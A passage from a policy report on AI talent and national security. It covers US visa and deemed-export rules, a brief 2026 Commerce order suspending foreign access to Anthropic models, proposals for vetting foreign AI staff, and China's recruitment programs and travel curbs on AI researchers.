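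An applicant's nationality determines whether she needs a certificate, but officials then assess her own plans and history. Under Proclamation 10043, a consular officer has less to consider, because a past affiliation can be enough to refuse a visa.

Canada restricts research grants instead of visas. Since 2024 it has refused federal grants for work in sensitive fields, including AI, if anyone on the project has ties to one of about a hundred listed institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Australia has its own deemed export rule, which since September 2024 has required a permit to pass controlled military and dual-use technology to most foreigners inside the country. These allied rules matter for American policy because a student who cannot get into the United States may well try Britain, Canada or Australia next.

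### The order of June 12, 2026

One unusual restriction on foreign AI researchers lasted eighteen days and may not have been aimed at them. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its restricted model Mythos 5, with safeguards to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Amazon and five other companies testing the release found a way around the safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the one technique the company had reviewed as narrow, and the flaws it exposed as minor ones that other public models could also find.

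On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before exporting two of its models to any country or giving any foreign person access to them, even inside the United States. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

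The directive was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that certain transactions now need a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one against all foreigners.

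Because of the deemed export rule, an export order could apply to foreign engineers working in San Francisco. If a company would need a license to send technology or source code to a country, it also needs one to share it with a citizen of that country in the United States, even by showing them a document or explaining the technology aloud. The rule goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer born in Wuhan who has become Canadian counts as Canadian. American permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign persons. Published work and ordinary university research are also exempt, so a Chinese doctoral student can read any published paper on how to train a model.

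Before June, this rule had little effect on AI companies, because the government controlled little of what their staff worked on. The letter made the two models controlled items for every destination. A chip designer from Canada can normally see much that a colleague from China cannot, but under the letter both needed a license to use Fable 5.

The law firm Mayer Brown doubted that the Commerce Department had the authority to issue the order. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the firm noted that the department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The order also broke with the department's long-standing view that remote use is not an export.

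Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including its own foreign employees. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company over the weekend. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

On June 26, Lutnick sent another letter that let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but left the order on Fable 5 in place. On June 30 he withdrew all the controls and wrote that the models no longer needed a license for export, "including deemed export", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In return, it promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, as Bove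 (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The order probably covered Anthropic's foreign staff unintentionally, through broad wording, since Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 as soon as he began to loosen it. But The Information reported that administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, and dropped the idea from an executive order after the industry objected.

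The order did almost nothing to keep knowledge from foreign researchers. An engineer who had spent a year helping to train Mythos 5 lost access to it for two weeks but still knew everything she had learned.

### Vetting individuals or limiting nationalities

Joseph Khawam and Tim Schnabel responded to the June order in a July Just Security article, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. They argue that AI companies should decide case by case what each foreign employee may see. The companies would do this through a "technology control plan", the written procedure that defense contractors and chipmakers have used for decades to comply with the deemed export rule.

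Under their proposal, the depth of the check depends on the damage an employee could do. For most staff, the company would check only immigration status and government blacklists. For people who use unreleased models or test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, it would also ask about regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens, and business ties. The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face something close to a government security clearance, with continuous monitoring. Companies would also log what employees ask internal models, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file.

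The plan is harder to apply to Chinese citizens. License exceptions let companies share some controlled technology with citizens of partner countries, but none covers China. A company must apply separately for each Chinese employee who needs such technology, and the employee can't do that work until the application is approved. Under the stricter regulations on military technology, the policy is to refuse Chinese citizens. Since a company can't always know in advance which regulations a model's answer will fall under, Khawam and Schnabel would probably keep Chinese citizens out of some weapons testing altogether, so their alternative to nationality limits still includes a narrow one.

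California law also hinders counterintelligence checks on job candidates. An employer there that hires an outside investigator must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers and offer a copy of the report, which defeats the purpose of the check. Khawam and Schnabel hope that the federal government will do the sensitive part of the vetting itself and give the company only a recommendation. Under a presidential memorandum from early June 2026, agencies may offer AI companies help with vetting.

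Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley had raised the opposite concern in April, when they asked nine AI companies how many Chinese nationals they employed, how many of those could access model weights, and which roles, if any, were closed to them. According to a 2025 report cited in their letter, China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese abroad as a matter of policy, and people with family or money on the mainland are especially vulnerable to pressure. This is a serious objection to vetting, because a background check covers only past conduct, and an honest engineer could pass one and later be pressured through her family. Stolen weights can also be used without further development, so a single failure could do serious harm.

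But this kind of pressure depends on family, and citizenship does not reliably show where a researcher's family lives. An American citizen with parents in Chengdu is as exposed as a Chinese citizen with parents there, but a nationality limit stops only the Chinese citizen. Repeated checks for family and financial ties would address the risk more directly, although they would also burden many people who have done nothing wrong.

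The dispute got a test case in October 2026. The FBI arrested a Saudi engineering lead at OpenAI on October 9, after the company's security staff found a recording device behind a conference room television on September 30, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor the FBI has found evidence that anything leaked. Prosecutors have charged him over the recording, but they have not charged him with espionage or said that he worked for a foreign government.

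Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire used the arrest to argue again that the industry should concentrate on hiring US citizens, according to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), which quotes several newspapers. A ban on Chinese nationals would not have stopped this man, while a ban on all foreigners would also have excluded a large part of the company's staff. If the allegations are true, the case is a stronger argument for vetting individuals. In a podcast interview the month before, the man had described a group of Saudi engineers in Silicon Valley, himself included, that advised organizations in the kingdom, among them a government insurance agency. The middle level of Khawam and Schnabel's checks should find such ties. The building's security also failed, as he allegedly got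 back into the room on October 5, five days after the discovery.

Companies have so far responded mostly by tightening security. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers want tighter limits on what all employees can access, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic recruiting former intelligence officers. It is harder to tell whether the government will go further. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government had still not published its framework for access to frontier models in October, so outsiders cannot check what it may require for foreign staff. Some OpenAI employees feared after the arrest that the administration would press the company not to hire foreigners. The Pentagon has already used the issue against Anthropic,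 OpenAI's rival. In March, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, listed Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China among the department's concerns about the company.

A general ban on foreign researchers would do enormous harm to American AI research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University found that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Khawam and Schnabel appear to cite this figure correctly, but their claim that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions looks badly wrong. The Carnegie count for 2025 is 21 percent. The United States has already lost much of the appeal to researchers that their argument relies on.

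### What the restrictions did to researchers

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 percent of those who had held federal grants now avoided applying for them. The true shares may be lower, because frightened scientists had more reason to respond and an advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped run the survey. The survey also took place while the China Initiative was publicly collapsing.

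Judging by the addresses on their papers, about 900 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States moved abroad in 2010, and 2,621 did in 2021. The number rose faster after the China Initiative began. The share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from 48 to 67 percent, so yearly moves there roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to about 1,760, while moves to other countries nearly doubled. Fear does not explain all of the increase, because the number of Chinese scientists in the United States had also grown, Chinese universities had far more money to offer, and the last two years fell in the pandemic.

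*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn and colleagues, 2024) better separates the effect of political tension from other changes by comparing ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others before and after US–China relations soured. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral program, and those who entered became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. In both cases they became more likely to go to another English-speaking country. These changes came before Proclamation 10043, so hostility alone was enough to deter some students.

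The study found that scientists in China began to cite American work much less, while Americans cited Chinese work as often as before. If citations track use, China was drawing less on American science, which is the aim of a policy of denial. Yet the average productivity of scientists in China did not fall, while that of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 percent.

*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence of harm to Chinese science. After the China Initiative began, Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans saw the average quality of their publications fall relative to that of comparable colleagues. The decline was greater for the most productive of these researchers and in fields that Americans dominated. AI was such a field in 2018, but Americans dominate it much less now.

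The rules seem to have affected AI researchers mainly by limiting who enters the United States, since most of the Chinese researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed there. The Institute of International Education counted about 373,000 Chinese students in the United States in 2019–20 and about 266,000 in 2024–25. Its autumn 2025 survey found 17 percent fewer new international students than a year earlier. The pandemic explains some of the fall in Chinese students, and better universities in China must explain some too.

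When a Chinese student stays away from the United States, China loses the tacit knowledge she might have picked up in an American laboratory, but it may gain her as a researcher. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that exclusion by nationality speeds up China's effort to build its own capacity. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar point, that researchers who lose federal funding on security grounds keep their ideas and look for money elsewhere.

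As a rough calculation, suppose 100 Chinese students would have come to the United States for doctorates in AI. Based on past behavior, about 90 would have stayed and 10 would have gone home with American training. If the United States refuses all 100 and they all make careers in China, China loses those 10 returnees but gains 100 researchers trained at home. China is worse off only if one returnee is worth more than ten researchers trained at home. If half the students go to Britain or Canada and stay there, that threshold falls to five.

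A few returnees probably are worth that much. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot is an obvious candidate, but no consular officer could have identified Yang among the other visa applicants. An average ratio of ten to one is hard to believe when more than half of DeepSeek's authors with known careers never worked or studied abroad. Broad limits on Chinese students have therefore most likely given China more AI capability than they have denied it.

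If half of the 100 students would have returned to China anyway, a ban that keeps all of them there hurts China as long as an American-trained researcher is worth more than two trained at home, which is easier to believe. By this measure, Proclamation 10043 may work better than a general ban if graduates of military-linked universities return more often than other Chinese students. The US government could publish their return rates, which would be better evidence of whether the proclamation works than the number of visas refused.

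The October 2022 rule on chip plants is probably the restriction that most clearly deprived China of expertise. It removed experienced people from factories that were using their skills at the time, and most of them had no Chinese passport to fall back on.

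## How China recruits researchers from abroad

Researchers who move to China under a government program usually work for a university, institute or company, which finds them and makes the offer. National, provincial and city governments add research money, housing and a title. China has launched more than 200 recruitment programs, according to *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. The best-known programs cover science and engineering in general, so AI researchers compete for places with chemists and cell biologists.

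### The terms of an offer

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), a large state funder of basic research, has, for example, run the Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas) since 2021. NSFC's *国家自然科学基金优秀青年科学基金项目（海外）项目指南* (2026), the guidelines for this year's round, requires a researcher to apply through a Chinese institution. She first signs a contract or a letter of intent with the institution, then fills in the application in Chinese or English. The institution checks the application and sends it to the foundation.

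Applicants must be 40 or younger and have a doctorate. They normally also need three unbroken years in a research or teaching job at a well-known university, institute or company laboratory outside China, so three years at Google would count. The foundation can shorten this period for someone with a foreign doctorate and an outstanding record.

A winner gets 1 to 3 million yuan (about $140,000 to $420,000) for three years of research on a subject she chooses. In return she must resign from any job abroad and work full time in China for at least three years.

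NSFC offered the same sums in its first round in 2021, so any increase in offers since then has come from other funders. Employers and local governments often add more than the national grant is worth. An advertisement from 江门双碳实验室, a laboratory in the southern city of Jiangmen, promises winners 2 to 4 million yuan from the laboratory and 3.5 to 9.5 million yuan of public research money. Even if the public money includes the national grant, the local share is larger. The city also pays up to 1.1 million yuan toward a home, or up to 6,000 yuan a month in rent until the recruit buys one. It helps recruits' spouses find work and gets their children into good public schools.

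The employer also offers a research group. Shenzhen University (2026) makes each winner a distinguished professor who can supervise doctoral students, and gives her one more faculty post for her team, a full-time research fellow and as many postdocs as she can recruit. The *Invitation to Apply for the 2026 National Natural Science Foundation of China* (2026) from China CDC, the national public health agency, lists AI among its recruitment fields and offers a team of at least four researchers and places for three new graduate students a year. A research group may matter more than the apartment to a postdoc who has spent years in someone else's laboratory.

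Cities and provinces run their own recruitment programs. These include Shanghai's Pujiang program and Shenzhen's Peacock Plan (Kwan, *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration*). Some local governments also pay people who bring in recruits. Shanghai's Qingpu district offers them up to 500,000 yuan for each high-level recruit, according to the Shanghai government's *Measures to attract global talents for Shanghai's Qingpu district* (2024).

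A researcher can hold only one national award of a given rank but can also receive local awards. The same person may therefore appear in the totals of a national, a provincial and a city program, so adding up those totals will overstate how many people have come.

### Thousand Talents and its successors

China began the Thousand Talents Program in 2008 to attract accomplished people from abroad. By 2015 it had recruited 5,208 people, according to *Tim Khang Testimony* (Khang, 2025), a statement to a US congressional commission. Tech Wire Asia's *Chip war* reports that employers had to find a job for a recruit's foreign spouse or pay the equivalent of a local salary. In 2010 China added Young Thousand Talents, a branch for researchers under 40. Unlike the main program, it gave returning Chinese the same benefits as foreigners.

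In 2011 the Communist Party's personnel department added a branch of the Thousand Talents Program for foreigners without Chinese ancestry. *Detailed Rules for the "Thousand Talents Program" High-Level Foreign Expert Project*, translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how officials chose recruits. An employer nominated a candidate, two groups of experts reviewed the nomination in turn, and a central working group decided. Each recruit got 1 million yuan from the central government and 3 to 5 million yuan in research money from the employer. Recruits had to spend nine months a year in China for at least three years, and they might have to repay part of the money if they broke the contract.

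The government wanted to recruit 50 to 100 such foreigners a year. Even if it had met that target from the start, it would have recruited 250 to 500 by the end of 2015, at most about a tenth of all Thousand Talents recruits.

The Thousand Talents Plan's fame became a problem because American investigators had begun to treat membership as a warning sign. In October 2018 the Chinese government started deleting online references to the plan, according to a Senate report posted by the USC US-China Institute. Universities stopped promoting it, its website dropped participants' names, and officials told recruiters not to use the plan's name in written notices.

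The main replacement is Qiming ("Enlightenment"), a program that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees. Reuters' *China quietly recruits overseas chip talent as US tightens curbs* (2023) describes it using more than 500 government documents and accounts from three people who knew about it. Qiming covers sensitive fields, including chips, and typically pays signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan. It doesn't publish the names of recruits, and central government websites don't mention it. Reuters found that thousands of people had applied to Qiming or related programs, but couldn't determine how many were accepted.

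The overseas fund for young scientists plays much the same role as Young Thousand Talents did, but China runs it openly, unlike its quiet program for sensitive fields. The fund held an additional round in the second half of 2025, which the Shanghai government's *SUTCM invites global talent to join new round* (2025) advertised in English.

China introduced the K visa on October 1, 2025. Young science and technology professionals qualify by age, education and work experience, without a job offer or an invitation, according to the Shanghai government's *K visa launched to attract STEM talent* (2025). The visa allows more entries and longer stays than the twelve older types. Holders may take part in academic and cultural exchanges, start companies and do business. Ordinary employment is not on the list, so someone who wants a job at Alibaba presumably still needs a work permit. The Chinese government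 announced the visa in August 2025, a month before Trump's $100,000 charge on H-1B workers, so it was not a response to that charge.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, proposes a "high-tech talent immigration system" and a state-led effort to attract leading experts with research freedom and internationally competitive pay, according to Strider's *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan*. Strider also says the city of Beijing has proposed a "New Thousand Talents Program" to recruit 1,000 top scientists in AI and a few other fields, mostly from the United States and Europe. Most of these plans are still proposals, and Strider has a reason to make them sound formidable because it sells security services to organizations that worry about losing technology to China.

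Foreigners can apply to nearly all the public programs. The overseas fund's rules explicitly include people without Chinese ancestry, and NSFC (2026) has a separate Research Fund for International Scientists. But Young Thousand Talents drew very few non-Chinese researchers, according to Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*. Qiming favors people who trained at top foreign universities, as many Chinese emigrants did. The K visa differs in that only foreigners need it, but some of its likely users are Chinese-born researchers who have taken another nationality.

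### Who accepted Young Thousand Talents offers

The best evaluation of any of these programs is Shi, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?*, which appeared in *Science*. It covers the first four groups of recruits, from 2011 to 2013, and compares those who came with 73 people who received an offer and turned it down. (SCCEI gives the number who came as 399 and Physics World as 339, so one of them has probably mistyped a digit.)

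| Before the move | Accepted the offer | Refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants a year, in 2010 dollars | $4,439 | $30,365 |

Researchers who refused had published about a fifth more than those who accepted, a modest difference, but the gap in their jobs was much larger. Most people who already had a professorship abroad and money to run a laboratory stayed where they were, while most of those who accepted were still working in other people's laboratories.

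News reports drew opposite conclusions from this. Physics World wrote that the program had succeeded in bringing home high-calibre young scientists, while Times Higher Education ran the headline *China's Young Thousand Talents fails to attract top scientists*. Both conclusions are defensible. Among young researchers in the United States with Chinese surnames, the recruits ranked in about the top 15 percent and those who turned down offers in about the top 10 percent. That is disappointing if the government wants a few world-leading scientists, but not if it needs several hundred good laboratory heads.

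Shi and colleagues then matched each returnee with a scientist of similar education and early record who had stayed in a university career abroad. After the move, the returnees published 27 percent more than their matches. They were also last author on about 2.4 times as many papers. In most sciences, that position goes to the head of the laboratory. With funding and team size held equal, that ratio fell to 1.4.

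The program gives people money and staff, so the lower figure mostly shows how it worked, not that it achieved less than it seemed to. A capable postdoc got her own laboratory several years earlier than she would have in the United States, and then produced as much as other laboratory heads.

AI researchers may gain less from this. The returnees' advantage was larger in chemistry and the life sciences, which depend heavily on equipment and big teams. Frontier AI research needs expensive equipment too, but 3 million yuan buys very little time on thousands of advanced chips. Such a grant suits a professor who trains students and works on smaller models.

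The program used less than 0.5 percent of China's budget for academic research and development, according to Physics World.

### The selection problem

Researchers who return to China differ from those who stay abroad in ways that a publication list doesn't fully show, so it is hard to know how much of the 27 percent comes from the move itself.

Even after matching, the estimated effect of moving to China could be too low or too high. Two postdocs in California may have the same degrees and the same number of papers, but one has a good chance of an American professorship and stays, while the other has struggled on the job market and takes a Chinese offer. If the second then publishes more, the matching understates what the move did for her, because she started from a weaker position than her record suggests. But Chinese officials also picked the returnees for their promise, after reading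 proposals and references that Shi and colleagues could not include in their matching. If the officials chose well, they picked people who were already likely to succeed, and the matching would overstate the effect of the move.

Some recruits may have come home even without the program. A postdoc with no faculty job abroad, for example, might have taken an ordinary post in Shanghai, so the government would have paid extra for no gain. Comparing people who accepted offers with people who refused them can't settle this, because everyone in the comparison had an offer. The officials who score the applications could run a better test by comparing how many narrowly successful and narrowly unsuccessful applicants ended up in China.

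SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a 2026 brief, covers returning scientists whether or not a program recruited them. It summarizes a working paper by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou, who analyzed more than 600,000 papers published in highly selective journals from 2003 to 2022. They inferred ethnicity from names and counted an ethnically Chinese author as a returnee when the author's address changed from a foreign institution to one in China. By this measure, 31 scientists returned in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Nearly 10,000 returned in all, more than half of them from the United States.

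Between 2003 and 2022, the stronger half of Chinese scientists in the United States became slightly more likely to return relative to the weaker half, with the difference in their chances of return shifting by about 3 percentage points. Nearly all of the shift came from chemistry. Chemists who returned later outperformed similar colleagues who stayed in the United States, while life scientists who returned fell behind theirs and physicists had mixed results. The data come from journals in chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science, so they include little computer science. Because the results vary so much among these fields, the findings for chemistry may not apply to AI.

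Ru and colleagues found that when scientists in China wrote their first paper with a returnee, the quality of their work, as measured by citations, rose by about 8 percent that year and about 15 percent three years later. These scientists already had foreign co-authors, so the gain probably isn't just the benefit of working with someone abroad. At a typical institution, one more returnee was also associated with a 17 percent gain among scientists who had never worked with a returnee or with anyone abroad. That last figure looks too high, because improving departments find it easier to hire returnees, and their other staff would be getting better anyway. The study accounts for how strong each institution already was, but that may not fully capture how fast it was improving.

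If even half of the effect on collaborators is real, counting only a returnee's own papers understates her contribution. This would matter particularly in AI, where researchers learn so much from each other by working side by side.

Kwan, using data from Xie and colleagues' survey paper, reports that 11,259 Chinese scientists moved from the United States to China between 2000 and 2021. Of these, 4,940 (44 percent) moved in the last four years of that period, just after China stopped advertising Thousand Talents. Qiming and the overseas fund partly replaced it, and American investigations were pushing people out, but a famous national program was evidently not necessary for returns to grow.

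### AI researchers who returned in 2025 and 2026

China has no public register of returning researchers, so much of the recent evidence comes from news reports about individuals. *Overseas scholars drawn to China's scientific clout, funding* (Teng, 2026), a report for the news agency AFP, found at least 20 prominent scientists and engineers who had moved to China in the past year. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) reported in July that dozens had moved since January. Some complained of too little funding or said that Chinese academics rarely get to lead projects in the West.

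Two of the ten people on that list are AI scientists. Ling Haibin, who created the first mobile app for identifying plants, left Stony Brook University in New York for Westlake University in Hangzhou. Liang Jie works on computer vision and earlier developed technology at Microsoft that was used in Windows Media Player and Blu-ray discs. Neither is known for building large language models.

People with that experience have mostly gone to companies. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead research on foundation models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Yao Shunyu, a researcher at OpenAI, joined Tencent the same year and became its chief AI scientist in December. By May 2026, headhunters in Beijing were promising Chinese-born staff at Meta, Google and OpenAI the pay of Silicon Valley without its problems, according to Financial Radars' *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home*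 (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report.

The best-paid specialists at Chinese AI companies now get 20 million yuan a year, about $2.8 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* mentions a robotics startup that advertised $18 million for a chief scientist, though the offer may have been partly publicity. The overseas fund gives a recruit at most 3 million yuan over three years, all of which must be spent on research, so the grant won't sway anyone choosing between OpenAI and Tencent.

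Companies also offer the work these researchers want to do. But according to a recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews, only about a dozen companies in China can still afford to train large models from scratch, which limits where researchers can go. These companies also recruit from each other. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team over the past year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. These moves don't increase the number of specialists in China, but they spread know-how that would otherwise stay inside one company.

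The state's clearest contribution came much earlier, through its universities. In 2004, four years before Thousand Talents existed, Tsinghua recruited Andrew Yao from Princeton. Yao had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. The government paid for his position and for the elite undergraduate computer science class he set up at Tsinghua. Yao Shunyu, who is not a relative, took that class, then did a doctorate at Princeton and worked at OpenAI. Tencent, a private company, paid to bring him back to China twenty years after Andrew Yao's recruitment.

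Public money can support a hire that looks entirely commercial. Shenzhen offers qualified returnees tax breaks and subsidies worth more than $700,000, according to Strider, and someone who joins a company there may be able to claim some of it. Reuters found a headhunter's advertisement that sought 5,000 overseas researchers for Chinese companies and tied the search to Qiming, with rewards of up to 15 million yuan per person.

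Even so, most of the Chinese researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed at American institutions. Across science and engineering, about 83 percent of recent Chinese doctoral graduates were still in the United States five years later, according to SCCEI, down from more than 90 percent in the early 2000s. Strider cites a LinkedIn survey in which 59 percent of Chinese doctoral students abroad planned to go home, up from 38 percent a year earlier. If they do, the stay rate will fall much further, but students often change their plans when they get a job offer.

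### Foreign recruits, part-time posts and legal risk

China has had little success recruiting researchers who have no family ties to the country, and foreigners remain a tiny share of its AI researchers. It occasionally recruits a prominent scientist, such as Omar Yaghi, who won the 2025 Nobel Prize in chemistry and joined Tsinghua in 2026 to lead a research center that uses AI. Younger foreigners also come, including a Tunisian doctoral student in Shanghai who told AFP of being impressed by the laboratories and the speed of building.

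Money doesn't remove the other obstacles. Academics told AFP about limits on academic freedom and a working culture that depends heavily on personal relationships. A Finnish forestry expert who had worked at Peking University grew uncomfortable with China's closeness to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Returnees may share some of these worries, but they speak the language and often have parents nearby.

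Some Chinese programs recruit foreign researchers for short visits. CSET's *2020 National Foreign Expert Project Application Guide* required individual experts to spend only one month a year in China. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC International Collaboration Program for European Early-Career Researchers* requires participants to spend 30 days a year there and keep their posts in Europe. A visitor can teach a method or advise students in a month but can't run a laboratory, so counting visitors as recruits overstates a country's success in recruiting.

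Part-time work in China has often led Chinese emigrants to move back full-time. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* gives the example of Duan Luming, a quantum scientist who left the University of Michigan for Tsinghua in 2018. Duan had joined a Chinese Academy of Sciences talent program in 2001 and helped set up Tsinghua's quantum center in 2010, while still at Michigan. China had therefore gained some benefit from Duan's work for years before the move.

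Such double careers became legally risky in the United States. Joining a Chinese program was not in itself a crime, but researchers who hid it could be prosecuted under the China Initiative. The best-known defendant was Charles Lieber, an American chemist at Harvard, whose Thousand Talents contract with a university in Wuhan paid up to $50,000 a month. A jury convicted him in 2021 of lying about his involvement in the program and of tax offenses, and in 2025 he took a full-time post in Shenzhen. Since 2022, US law has also barred members of foreign talent programs it defines as "malign" from federally funded research.

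The overseas fund avoids part of this danger by requiring winners to resign from their foreign jobs. But an applicant signs an agreement with a Chinese institution before she knows whether she has won. If she is working on an American federal grant at the time, she may have to disclose the agreement, and she may have to explain it to her employer even if her application fails.

Qiming deals with the risk through secrecy. Because it can't publish the names of its winners, it can't use them to attract other researchers and has to rely on middlemen. One headhunter promised "diamonds, bags, cars, and houses" to anyone who recommended a successful candidate. Secrecy also rules out studies like the one Shi and colleagues did of Young Thousand Talents, which started from a public list of names.

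## How China, Russia and Iran keep researchers from leaving

China has to keep the researchers it persuades to return from abroad and the much larger number it trains at home. It long relied on incentives to keep researchers in its private AI industry, but since 2025 it has also restricted when some of them can travel. Russia and Iran have less money and fewer advanced chips to offer, so both offer young men relief from military service to keep them.

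### Shares and research posts in China

Chinese AI companies, like American ones, pay senior researchers partly in shares that they receive over several years. Suppose a company promises a researcher 8 million yuan of shares in four equal yearly parts. If she leaves after eighteen months, she keeps 2 million and gives up 6 million. A company that wants to keep her makes a new grant before the old one runs out, so that she would always give up some shares by leaving.

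Shares in an unlisted company are worth little to an employee who can't sell them. ByteDance regularly buys shares back from its staff, and its August 2025 offer valued the company at more than $330 billion. Two developers of large models, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave their employees' shares a market price. A listing can also make it harder to keep employees, because people who have sold their shares can afford to leave.

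A researcher with a share grant loses the same 6 million yuan whether she leaves for Tencent or for Google. A rival that wants her badly enough will make up the loss, as the many departures from ByteDance's model team suggest. Grants therefore help China keep researchers only where foreign employers won't pay as much as Chinese ones.

Long-term funding gives researchers a reason to stay. The National Natural Science Foundation of China gives winners of its fund for distinguished young scholars up to 4 million yuan over five years. It then selects up to a fifth of them for another 8 million, and up to half of those for a further 16 million. Researchers who pass every round receive up to 28 million yuan over fifteen years, more than half of it in the last five. Those who move abroad before then give up the chance at the largest grant.

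### China's travel curbs

Chinese authorities have published only two of the measures that affect travel by AI staff. News organizations reported the other four, citing anonymous sources.

| Measure | Date | Who it affects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid the United States | Early 2025 | Leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers | Anonymous sources |
| Passports held at DeepSeek | Reported March 2025 | Key research staff | Anonymous sources |
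| Approval before foreign travel | Reported May 2026 | Top AI staff at private firms | Anonymous sources |
| State Council Order 837 | In force July 1, 2026 | Companies and residents investing abroad | Published law |
| State Council Order 841 | In force September 15, 2026 | Citizens who break technology export rules, among others | Published law |
| Approval for relatives' travel | Reported September 2026 | Families of some AI and chip executives | Anonymous sources |

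In 2025, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province advised AI executives to avoid traveling to the United States but did not formally ban it, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story. Officials feared that travelers would give away confidential information or that a foreign government would detain executives as bargaining chips, according to Timsina's (2025) account of the Journal's report, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. The second fear had a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States.

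NDTV, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding key researchers' passports so that they could not go abroad without approval. DeepSeek then had about 130 employees. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, it was unclear how many of them had given up their passports, or whether the company or the government had ordered it.

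The government's role is clearer in the 2026 reports. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) says that government agencies had begun requiring people in advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before traveling abroad. Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) notes that China had for years held the passports of academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies. Restricting staff at private AI companies was new, and it wasn't clear whether officials chose people by seniority or by role.

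In September, China extended the requirement to the families of some AI and chip executives. Their spouses and children now need Beijing's approval even for short trips, according to *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times. Officials plan to add more people over time. Executives have a strong reason to return from a trip if their children are still in China.

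Most later articles repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so they add little evidence. The best public support is the case of Manus, an AI startup that two Chinese nationals founded in Beijing and later moved to Singapore. Prior (2026) reports in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that after Meta agreed to buy Manus for $2 billion in December 2025, Beijing blocked the deal and barred the founders from leaving China.

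### What the published rules allow

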